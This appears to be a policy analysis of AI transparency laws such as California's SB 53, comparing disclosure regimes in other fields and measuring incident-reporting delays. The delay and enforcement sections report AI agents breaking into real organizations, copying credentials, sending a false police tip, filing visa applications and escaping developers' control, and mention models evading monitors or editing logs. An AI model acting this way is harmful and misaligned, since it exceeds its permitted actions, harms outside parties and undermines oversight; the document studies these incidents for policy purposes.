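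One problem is that the two groups include different companies. Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver appear only in the later group. Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the only companies in both. Anthropic's figure rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. There are also so few revisions that a single unusually large or careless one can change the result.

The date is also an imperfect dividing line. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, so companies had three months to prepare, and any improvement they made in that time would be counted as coming before the law took effect. The EU's rules for general-purpose models had taken effect in August 2025, which makes it hard to tell which law caused a later change. A company may also rely on a different document under SB 53 from the one Zhu examined. Anthropic's compliance framework is a likely example,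 but outsiders can't check its revisions because the company has withdrawn the three earlier versions.

A weakness of these measurements is that Zhu used AI models to help sort the changes and check the results, and no second person did the sorting independently. The models often disagreed about whether an explanation was clear or vague, and the 60% and 67% figures depend on that distinction.

A better test would compare companies that SB 53 covers with companies it doesn't, over the same period. Suppose the covered companies went from publishing 40% of the items on a checklist to 60%, while the others went from 40% to 55%. The 15-point rise among the others would suggest that the law caused perhaps 5 points of the covered companies' 20-point rise. This estimate would be rough, because the uncovered companies are mostly smaller and might have changed at a different pace anyway.

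The next edition of the Transparency Index could supply some of the data. The 2025 edition is a useful baseline because it scored models that companies had chosen as their flagships by May of that year, well before SB 53. But the comparison would be meaningful only if the researchers asked the same questions again and scored enough of the same companies.

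## What has mandatory publication achieved in other fields?

Governments have long made companies publish unflattering facts about themselves, and researchers have measured the effects in restaurants, mines, drug research and chemical plants. The results are mixed, and the most famous one is probably wrong. Economists also have an argument that such laws shouldn't be needed.

### Why good firms might disclose without a law

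Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose three companies sell similar AI models. Plover's is the safest, followed by Tern's and then Dunlin's. A customer who knew this would pay $90 a month for Plover's model, $60 for Tern's and $30 for Dunlin's. Each company can publish test results for free, and anyone can check them.

If nobody publishes, customers can't tell the models apart, so they pay $60, the average value, for any of them. Plover is losing $30 per customer, so it publishes. Customers now know that a silent company is either Tern or Dunlin, and they will pay it only $45. Tern's model is worth more than that, so Tern publishes too. Only Dunlin is still silent, so customers can infer that its model is the worst. Economists call this unraveling. Where it works, voluntary publication informs the public as well as a law would.

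It works only under certain conditions, and small changes to the example break it:

- **Disclosure must be cheap.** If publishing costs Tern $20 per customer, perhaps because the results help its rivals, Tern keeps $40 by publishing and $45 by staying silent. It stays silent, and customers can't tell it from Dunlin.
- **Customers must be able to verify the results.** Otherwise Dunlin can claim to be as safe as Plover.
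- **Customers must notice silence.** If half of them don't, and go on paying $60, Dunlin earns an average of $45 by staying silent and only $30 by publishing.

Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. A system card is inexpensive to write, but a bad result in it may help a competitor or a plaintiff. Outsiders can rarely repeat a developer's tests, and Bommasani and colleagues point to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation, so even an honest result may mislead. The third condition holds in part. Researchers noticed when Google and xAI released models without system cards, but outsiders can't notice a company's silence about an internal incident they have never heard of. Under voluntary disclosure, developers' transparency scores range from 14 to 95 out of 100, which doesn't look like complete unraveling.

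Voluntary disclosure can remain incomplete even when the information is official and easy to post. In 2011, Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants choose whether the county would post their hygiene grades online. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to post, as the theory of unraveling predicts. But among restaurants with an A, the cleanest were less likely to post than those that had barely earned it.

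When a restaurant with an excellent reputation doesn't post its grade, the likely reason is that its reputation already reassures diners. According to the American Economic Association, a diner who sees five-star reviews and no grade may assume the best, perhaps wrongly. A developer known for its caution might skip a disclosure for the same reason.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. Inspectors had scored kitchens for years, but restaurants didn't have to show diners the results. Starting in January 1998, each restaurant got a card after its next inspection: A for a score of 90 or more, B for the 80s, C for the 70s, and the bare score for anything lower.

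Each of the 88 incorporated cities in the county could decide whether to require restaurants to display their cards, and some took many months. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie used these delays to compare restaurants that had to display their cards with restaurants that could choose. They followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998, using inspection records and confidential tax data.

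| Estimated effect of the cards | Display compulsory | Display optional |
|---|---|---|
| Hygiene score | Up 4.4 points | Up 3.25 points |
| Revenue with an A | Up 5.7% | Up 3.3% |
| Revenue with a B | Up 0.7% | Not clearly different from an A |
| Revenue with a C | Down 1% | Not clearly different from an A |
| Hospital admissions for food-related illness (now disputed) | Down 20% | Down 13% |

Scores rose almost as much where display was optional, which seems to support the unraveling theory. Jin and Leslie warn against reading much into this, because those restaurants may have been preparing for their city to make display compulsory.

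The revenue figures are stronger evidence against the theory. An A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B where display was compulsory, but the study detected no loss of revenue from a B where display was optional. News coverage had stressed the compulsory rule, so diners who saw no card probably assumed that the inspector hadn't come yet. Where display was optional, a restaurant could withhold a poor grade without penalty.

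Some of the improvement in scores was also an illusion. After the cards were introduced, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A. Inspectors were almost certainly overlooking occasional violations to keep restaurants from getting a B.

The fall in hospital admissions made the study famous, because it suggested that kitchens really had become safer. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the result came up in 61% of the policy debates it identified. The paper reproduced the original numbers, but extending the hospital data back to 1983 showed that a record salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California in the years before grading began, and that admissions in Los Angeles had been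 falling since 1994.

They then ran the original analysis on the other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading rules, and found the same apparent effect. When they compared Los Angeles with those counties, using a model that let food-related and other digestive illnesses follow separate trends, the effect disappeared.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result in a reply. They still found a larger fall in Los Angeles than in the rest of California, but no significant difference from the rest of Southern California. They suggested that grading in Los Angeles may have improved restaurants in nearby counties. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant effect, so the outbreak looks like the better explanation.

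Ho and colleagues' criticism doesn't apply to the findings on scores and revenue, which they didn't re-examine. The grades got diners' attention and gave restaurants a reason to care about their scores, but nobody has shown that fewer people got sick.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

Evidence from mining is stronger. In April 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law that mostly deals with banks. The clause required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to list their serious safety citations in their quarterly and annual reports, and to file a notice within four business days of receiving an "imminent danger order".

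All of this information was already public. The federal mine-safety agency had run an online database since 2000 and typically posted inspection results within a day. The new law only required companies to repeat it elsewhere.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines owned by the 151 affected companies with mines whose owners weren't registered with the SEC. After the law took effect, citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% at the affected companies' mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13%. The working paper puts the accompanying loss at about 0.9%, which it describes in one place as lower labor productivity and in another as extra labor costs as a share of revenue.

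Christensen and colleagues have decent evidence against the possibility that public anger after the disaster would have pushed the registered companies to improve anyway. The two groups had followed similar trends for the previous decade, and they had reacted alike to a 2006 safety law that covered every mine and was also passed after fatal accidents. Inspectors don't seem to have been more lenient with the registered companies either, since the minor citations that companies didn't have to list did not increase.

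Repeating public information probably worked because it reached investors. A company's share price fell by an average of 0.41% around the filing of a danger notice. Mutual funds also sold shares, especially funds that advertise socially responsible investing. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that funds cut their holdings more than twice as much when a notice appeared in both an SEC filing and on the agency's website as when it appeared on the website alone. The journal version of the study, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), also gives greater awareness as the likely cause.

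*Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that showing hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A pop-up warning about the worst kitchens cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to receive another.

California lets a developer publish its transparency report on its own website, where a hospital's purchasing department may never see it. The mining results suggest that putting the same facts into a standard purchasing form could matter more than lengthening the report. But those results depended on pressure from the stock market, and a privately held developer has no daily share price.

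### Clinical trials

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of the trial's main completion date. The format leaves little room for vagueness because sponsors fill in tables on who took part, what happened to them, the main outcomes and any adverse events, as Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026) describes. Regulators took about a decade to publish the rule that settled which trials the law covered.

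*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre) covers every identifiable trial due to report under the US rule by September 2019. Of 4,209 trials, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. Companies did better than universities and other non-industry sponsors. The US government did worst, reporting on time for 31% of its trials.

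The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for reporting a trial's results late, so a year's delay on a single trial could cost over $3.6 million. DeVito and colleagues found no sign that regulators had taken any enforcement action, and compliance had stopped improving by mid-2018.

The FDA has since become more active. On 30 March 2026 it wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, asking them to comply voluntarily. The FDA found that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry, according to RTTNews' *FDA Reminds 2200 Sponsors And Researchers To Disclose Trial Results* (2026). The figure for 2019 was 36%, but the two counts define the covered trials differently, and the FDA's doesn't show how many results arrived late. In October the agency sent formal noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay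 and Addex Pharma, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026).

A law can achieve something even if many people break it. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined the trials behind newly approved neuropsychiatric drugs. All 41 trials covered by the law had results on the registry, compared with 10 of the 101 that predated it.

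The bigger gain was in bad news. Of 29 earlier trials that hadn't shown a clear benefit, 10 never appeared in a journal and 7 appeared with a misleading interpretation. Of the six later ones, all appeared and only one was misleading. Six is a tiny sample, and companies seeking approval for a drug have unusually good reasons to keep the FDA happy. But where the law almost never applies, reporting is rare: *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that about 90% of those universities' completed trials had no results there. (Some may have published elsewhere.)

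Outsiders can also check published tables. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared registry entries for late-stage trials with articles about the same trials in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of cases.

Most of this research was possible because sponsors must register their clinical trials as well as report the results, so anyone can count the trials with results missing. DeVito and colleagues run a public website that tracks each sponsor's record. Frontier AI laws have no similar registration requirement. Without a register of frontier models, nobody will be able to calculate what share of them have the reports the law requires.

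### Toxic releases

The Toxics Release Inventory is the oldest of these programs and the hardest to judge. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories above a certain size must report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and land. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures for each factory.

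James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies in the US Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. Reported releases of the chemicals the inventory originally covered fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1999.

These reported reductions are uncertain evidence of success because factories usually estimate their releases rather than measure them. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton, in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the monitors didn't always show the large reductions that factories reported. In many kinds of real data, 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the rarest, in known proportions. The reports on lead and nitric acid didn't fit this pattern, which made them look suspicious.

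Reporting thresholds can also make progress appear greater than it is. If a factory must report a chemical once it uses 10,000 pounds a year, and it cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900, its entire release of that chemical disappears from the inventory even though its emissions have barely changed. The same could happen in AI if a developer trained a model with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations.

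The inventory also covered the whole country at once, and other pollution rules were tightening in the same years. Without a clean comparison group, it's impossible to say how much of the real decline came from publication.

### Billions of records from online platforms

Of these cases, the EU's Digital Services Act covers the industry closest to AI and produces by far the most data. Since 2023, the largest online platforms have had to publish reports on how they moderate content. They must also write a "statement of reasons" for individual decisions to remove or restrict users' posts, and submit it to a public database that holds billions of these statements.

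In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analyzed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. They found that the platforms only partly followed the intended structure. A remarkable share of the data was inconsistent with the platforms' own transparency reports, and X's data was the most inconsistent.

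The records also leave out the posts, so a researcher can count how many a platform removed for harassment on a given day but can't judge whether it was right to remove them. She may learn less about a platform's judgment from three hundred million of these entries than from fifty complete cases.

The platforms' periodic reports were tedious to compare because each company chose its own layout. The European Commission eventually imposed a common template for data collected from July 2025.

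### What the better programs had in common

The best evidence that publication changed behavior comes from restaurant grades and mine-safety filings. In both cases, government inspectors produced the information and companies only had to disclose it. AI developers write their own transparency reports, so a closer parallel is the toxic-release estimates, which companies also produce themselves.

A standard format also helped, because diners could compare two restaurants by their letter grades. But a standard format isn't enough, as the platforms' inconsistent records show. Officials also have to define each field tightly enough that two companies with the same facts would fill it in the same way.

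The information also has to reach someone who can act on it. A diner can choose another restaurant, and a fund manager can sell shares. The comparison with frontier AI is weakest here, because the people at risk often aren't customers. If Heron's agents break into a logistics firm that isn't a Tern customer, the firm can't punish Tern by canceling a subscription. Investors in mining companies weren't the ones at risk in the mines either, but they still reacted to danger orders, perhaps because they expected fines and closures. Customers and investors may respond to AI incidents in the same way if those incidents cost developers money.

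Finally, a disclosure law does little if companies expect no consequence for withholding information. In the cities where display was optional, restaurants with a B seem to have lost nothing by not posting their grade card, because diners misunderstood its absence. Trial sponsors ignored the reporting deadline more often than not, although they faced huge fines on paper.

### Why frontier AI is harder

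Los Angeles had more than 20,000 restaurants and the mining study covered 151 companies, while the US frontier AI laws probably cover closer to ten. With so few companies, a single analyst could read every transparency report in a few days, but researchers have too few cases to measure a law's effects reliably.

Serious incidents are also rare, at least as the law defines them. Ho and colleagues first looked at the Los Angeles data because they were planning a randomized trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding county. They found that even a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness would be hard to detect, because the numbers vary so much by chance. Los Angeles County had between 309 and 431 such admissions a year. If California receives four reports of critical safety incidents in a year, a 13% improvement, the size of the one in mining injuries, would be about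 half an incident.

Quality is the hardest thing to measure. A Los Angeles inspector took off five points for food at the wrong temperature, three for evidence of cockroaches and two for a dirty toilet. People can dispute those numbers, but the violations are easy to recognize. Nobody has agreed on how many points to take off for a model that edits its own logs, and there is no reliable way to tell whether it would do so when no one is testing it. If a state gave models letter grades anyway, their scores might soon cluster just above the cutoff for an A.

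Some facts about a developer are much easier to define than the safety of its model. An official can check whether a company ran the tests it promised in its framework, when, on which version of the model, and whether an outside firm took part. The automated-vehicle crash reports work roughly this way, since they record facts about each crash and don't grade how safely a car drives.

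## How late do the reports arrive?

California's transparency reports are due by the day a model is released, so lateness is mainly a problem with incident reports. Before the public can read about an incident, someone at the company has to notice it, classify it, and report it. The state then has to review the report and publish something. SB 53 sets a firm deadline for only part of this process.

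| Interval | Limit under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| From the event until the developer notices it | None |
| From noticing it until the developer decides it is a critical safety incident | Unclear, because the act doesn't define "discovering" |
| From discovery to filing | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| From filing to the state's review | None |
| From review to publication | The next yearly report |

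The statute's text on Counsel Stack counts the deadline from the discovery of an incident. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee instead wrote of reports "within 15 days of the incident". That deadline would be far stricter, because a company that noticed an incident on the sixteenth day would already have missed it.

### Measuring the delay at Anthropic

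Anthropic has published enough dates to show what takes up the time before a report. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests to find out whether Claude, its family of AI models, had done anything similar.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins at real organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January. A wider search then found the false tip to the Philadelphia police and the visa applications.

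Where a source gives only a month, the table shows the shortest and longest delays that month allows. "Late September" means 21 to 30 September.

| What Claude did | Date in 2026 | Anthropic found it | Those affected were told | Public account | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into one organization | January | August or early September (182 days or more) | By 9 September | 9 September | 221–251 days |
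| Earliest of three other break-ins | April | 24 July (85–114 days) | 27 July (3 days later) | 30 July (3 days later) | 91–120 days |
| Filed one visa application | May | Late September (113–152 days) | 8 or 9 October (8–18 days later) | 9 October | 131–161 days |
| Sent a false tip to police | 18 July | 28 September (72 days) | 7 October (9 days later) | 9 October (2 days later) | 83 days |
| Filed 19 visa applications | August (disputed) | Late September (21–60 days) | 8 or 9 October (8–18 days later) | 9 October | 39–69 days |

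The last row depends on which news report is right. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates all the visa applications to 2026. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025, which would make the total delay more than 400 days. Anthropic's own report doesn't name the State Department, so it doesn't settle which date is right.

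In the first four rows, Anthropic didn't know about the incident for at least four-fifths of the total delay. Evidence of the April break-in had been in the company's records for about three months before Anthropic looked for it. Its staff and software then searched 141,006 test runs and identified all three break-ins by the second day.

Anthropic managed to reach two of the three victim organizations in July, and they hadn't detected the intrusion either. The Philadelphia police website had filtered out the false tip as spam, so no detective saw it.

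The police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Going by the dates in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, the delay was 81 days. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the incident, which was a failure of monitoring, and only nine more to report it.

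Anthropic has a partial excuse for taking until late September. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) explains that the search started with hacking tests and incidents as severe as the break-ins, then moved on to less severe ones. That order seems right, since a stolen password can do more damage than a tip that lands in a spam folder.

None of these incidents appears to meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, so the table doesn't show whether anyone missed a California deadline. It also covers only one company, which searched its records and published the dates, and a developer that never searched would not appear in the table.

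The table probably understates the usual delay as well, because it can include only incidents that someone has found. Suppose ten of Tern's agents misbehave in January, and Tern finds six of the cases within two months and the other four after a year. Anyone who calculates the average delay in June will count only the first six and conclude that Tern finds problems quickly.

### From January to January

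When an incident does qualify, California's timetable can add a much longer delay after the company reports it. Suppose Tern discovered a critical safety incident on 2 January 2026, the day after SB 53 took effect, and reported it on 17 January, the last day allowed. The state's first yearly report is due on 1 January 2027. The public could therefore wait 364 days from discovery, 349 of them after the state received Tern's report, and would then see the incident only as part of a total.

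An incident discovered late in the year can take longer to appear in a yearly report. If Tern discovers one on 20 December 2026, it has until 4 January 2027 to file. By then the first yearly report is already due, and California's list of agency reports gives the next due date as 1 January 2028, 377 days after discovery.

The delay can exceed 377 days because the yearly report covers incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has "reviewed" since the last report, and the act sets no deadline for a review.

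| Tern discovers the incident | Tern files | The state finishes its review | First yearly report that must count it | Days from discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2026 | 17 January 2026 | February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 364 |
| 20 December 2026 | 4 January 2027 | February 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 377 |
| 1 November 2026 | 16 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 426 |
| 1 November 2026 | 16 November 2026 | 10 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 792 |

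The case in the last row would happen only if the office were unusually slow, but nothing in the reporting section prevents it. If the office reviews incidents at a steady rate through the year, the average time between review and publication will be about six months.

The office also needs time to write the report, so it may stop counting some weeks before the end of the year. Its other reports can appear long after the period they cover. Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* lists an account of its cybersecurity center's spending in the 2023–24 fiscal year among the reports for 2025, which began six months after that fiscal year ended. The state's list has separate columns for the due date and the filing date, so readers will be able to see whether the incident reports are late.

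A frontier model can be replaced in less than a year. The January break-in involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had already introduced Opus 5 when it disclosed the break-in in September. If Tern replaced its best model every two months, it would be on its sixth replacement by the time the public saw a total that included the first model's failure.

### What the delay is for

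Companies have good reasons to wait before announcing an incident. They may still be trying to stop it, they may not understand it yet, and the announcement may point attackers to an unfixed weakness.

Anthropic stopped the activity quickly. It halted all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day the search began, and when it discovered the false police tip, it shut down the automated process that had sent the tip. Containment can be much harder. At OpenAI, agents took over part of the company's own infrastructure three days after Hugging Face announced the attack. But containment usually justifies a delay of days or weeks.

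Accuracy is a stronger reason. In July, Anthropic thought there had been three break-ins and judged them closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open, so Claude often mistook real companies for part of the exercise.

By September the count was four, and Anthropic now identified two recurring problems with Claude's own behavior. Claude tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of its task. Someone who read only the July account might have concluded that fixing the network settings would be enough.

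A developer can often protect vulnerable systems by leaving details out of a report rather than delaying it. In October, Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organizations and some details of each case, partly at the organizations' request. This let it publish 11 days after discovering the police tip.

Delayed reporting mostly harms people outside the company that delays. In one of the break-ins, Claude copied an organization's credentials (passwords and access keys) and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The organization had no reason to change those credentials until Anthropic told it about the break-in.

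Late discovery can also let the same failure happen again. All four break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner, with the same kind of unintended internet connection. If anyone had noticed the first break-in in January, Anthropic and its partner could have checked the other tests and might have prevented the later three.

The reasons for delay apply only weakly to California's yearly totals. A count doesn't help an attacker, and the office can correct it later. SB 53 nevertheless allows the longest wait for these totals, even though delay is least justified for them. The reporting section doesn't appear to stop the office from releasing totals every quarter. But with so few developers, a count that rose from zero to one just after a well-known incident might identify the company.

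### A short notice, then a full report

A two-stage rule would require a short public notice soon after discovery and, later, a fuller account explaining what went wrong. The notice could name the developer and the model, give the dates of the event and its discovery, and state whether the danger had passed and whether anyone else needed to act.

Anthropic and OpenAI both did something like this voluntarily, with an early disclosure and a later analysis. Anthropic published its first account of the break-ins six days after finding them, and its analysis of Claude's behavior 41 days after that. OpenAI identified its agents as the Hugging Face attackers on 21 July and published its technical report 36 days later. If Anthropic had waited until it understood the break-ins, the public would have heard nothing until September. Its later analysis corrected a wrong number and a misleading explanation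 in the first account.

California's four-item incident form already resembles the short notice, and the final report under the EU Code of Practice resembles the second stage. But both go to the authorities, not the public.

People may remember the notice and not read the report, because the first version of an incident is news and a correction six weeks later may not be. A regulator could reduce this risk by keeping both documents on one page and marking the changes. It could also limit the notice to facts unlikely to change and bar the company from including its theory of the cause. Anthropic's July account would have held up better under that rule.

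A company might also publish the notice and never finish the report, so the notice should give a due date for the report, perhaps 60 or 90 days away. Some incidents will need longer. Anthropic agreed to an outside investigation of the break-ins, which METR would run for an initial eight weeks with an option to extend. A company that extends its deadline could be required to explain why publicly, so that the report isn't forgotten.

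A public notice would add to the legal risk Hoefer describes, because it would make the date of discovery public. A company might respond by delaying when it officially "discovers" anything. Starting the reporting period at the first reasonable suspicion would make that harder, and the company could withdraw the notice if the suspicion proved unfounded.

Two-stage reporting would not shorten the months before anyone notices an incident. To do that, a law would need to require developers to search their records on a schedule. If Tern searched its agents' logs every 30 days, an incident that the search can detect would go unnoticed for at most 30 days, and for about 15 on average.

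Anthropic's later search suggests that this is feasible even for a very large company. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known break-ins again and no others of similar severity. One weakness of using Claude to check Claude is that a model may overlook in a transcript the same things it overlooked during the test.

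A scheduled search also works only if it covers the right records. Anthropic's quick search in July missed the January break-in because it left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across those transcripts only while gathering material for METR. A developer should therefore have to report which records it searched as well as what it found.

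## Who checks the reports, and can the duties be enforced?

Faster reports are useful only if they are accurate, but a developer may not know what its models did, or may know and leave something out. California alleges both in the lawsuit it brought against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

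OpenAI counted those 80 cases itself, and International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that they are not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but nobody could have worked out the number from what OpenAI had published.

### What a fine costs a developer

SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only California's Attorney General can sue for them. A company can be penalized for failing to publish or file a required document, failing to report an incident, making a false statement that the law forbids, or failing to follow its own frontier AI framework.

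SB 53's penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A developer with $200 million in revenue that releases a frontier model without a transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Tern, with its $2 billion in revenue, the Commission's limit would be $60 million.

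| | Largest fine for one violation | Share of Tern's yearly revenue | Time Tern takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | 0.05% | About 4 hours |
| New York and Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.15% | About 13 hours |
| European Union | $60 million | 3% | 11 days |

Suppose Tern has promised in its framework to run a test that would delay its next model by a week and cost it $10 million in sales. Skipping the test would save money even if Tern were certain to pay California's maximum fine. The total fine could be larger if a court treated each day or each missing document as a separate violation, but SB 53 doesn't specify how to count them.

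A public finding that Tern broke the law might cost it more than the fine, especially if hospitals and government agencies stopped buying from it. But the chance of getting caught matters at least as much as the size of the fine. Sponsors of clinical trials missed most of their deadlines while regulators didn't impose the heavy fines available to them.

### False statements made in good faith

SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Suppose Tern tests Heron on twenty easy cases and writes that Heron can't evade Tern's monitors, and Heron then evades them. To win, the state would have to show that Tern didn't believe its statement or that twenty easy cases were an unreasonable basis for it.

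A decent argument for the exception is that AI testing is a young science, and a company that could be fined for every honest mistake would publish as little as possible. But because the science is young, it has no agreed standard of testing, so the state would struggle to prove that a weak test was unreasonable.

The exception covers only statements. A developer that fails to follow its framework can't use it as a defense, however sincere its mistake.

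### Auditors, and who should pick them

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. An auditor can check things that a reader of a transparency report can't, such as whether Tern ran a test and which version of Heron it tested. But the auditor judges the company against its own framework. She can find a violation if Tern promised to test for cyberattacks every month using a named set of tasks and skipped the test in March, but she will have trouble finding one if Tern promised only "appropriate testing".

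California has no such mandate. CalMatters reports that Governor Newsom has accelerated laws that create a registry of AI auditors (AB 1405) and set standards for them (SB 813). The version of SB 813 that State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have let private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers a defense against some injury lawsuits. That defense would have given developers a strong reason to get certified, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

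The expert panel whose recommendations Newsom released in November 2026 wants to require independent testing. The state would license auditors and could revoke the license of any that lacked independence or technical skill. The panel also asks California to consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting them choose their own.

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies because they want to keep working with them. No one at Tern has to ask for a favorable report, because an auditor knows that a harsh one may be her last.

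The best evidence for assigning auditors comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

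The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much assignment alone would achieve. Pollution is also easier to recheck than a model's behavior, since a second inspector can put a probe in the same chimney. And Gujarat had plenty of auditors to assign, while few organizations can examine a frontier model. One of the best known, METR, has already been inside OpenAI and has agreed to investigate Anthropic. A state that excluded everyone with such ties might have to send in people who had never seen a frontier developer's systems.

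The panel would add a surcharge to auditors' fees to help pay for CalCompute, a planned public computing service. The surcharge would give companies a small extra reason to choose a cheap audit over a thorough one. A flat yearly charge would avoid this problem.

### Which employees can speak up

Someone inside the company may know that a report is false before an auditor does. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Tern can't retaliate against such an employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people within the company that Tern has broken the act. She is also protected if she tells them that Tern's work poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, provided she has reasonable cause to believe it.

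Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and tell them every month what the company has done in response.

The engineer who runs Tern's software servers may not qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protections, although the first signs of trouble at OpenAI appeared on servers of that kind. The protections also leave out contractors and former employees, and they don't cover anyone for talking to a journalist.

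California's general whistleblower law fills part of this gap. It protects any employee who reports to the government what she reasonably believes is a violation of law, so the server engineer could safely report that Tern had broken its framework. It may not protect her if she reports something dangerous but legal. This omission is serious because most known incidents of 2026 seem to have fallen below SB 53's reporting threshold.

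The November recommendations would extend protection to contractors and former employees. The EU's whistleblower directive already covers both and has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Former employees are especially useful witnesses because they can't be fired, though they may still fear a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement.

Legal protection may not be enough if staff don't trust it. In its suit, California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, NPR reports, though no court has tested that allegation.

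### What the European Commission can demand

The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluation can include access to source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the EU market.

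A developer can face a fine for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even if the model turns out to be safe. This gives the Commission a way to check the model reports it receives. If Tern writes that Heron failed to escape from a test environment, officials can ask for the test records, and Tern risks a fine of up to $60 million if it withholds some of them.

These powers are only a few months old, so there is little record of how the Commission uses them. The Commission also doesn't have to publish what it learns through them.

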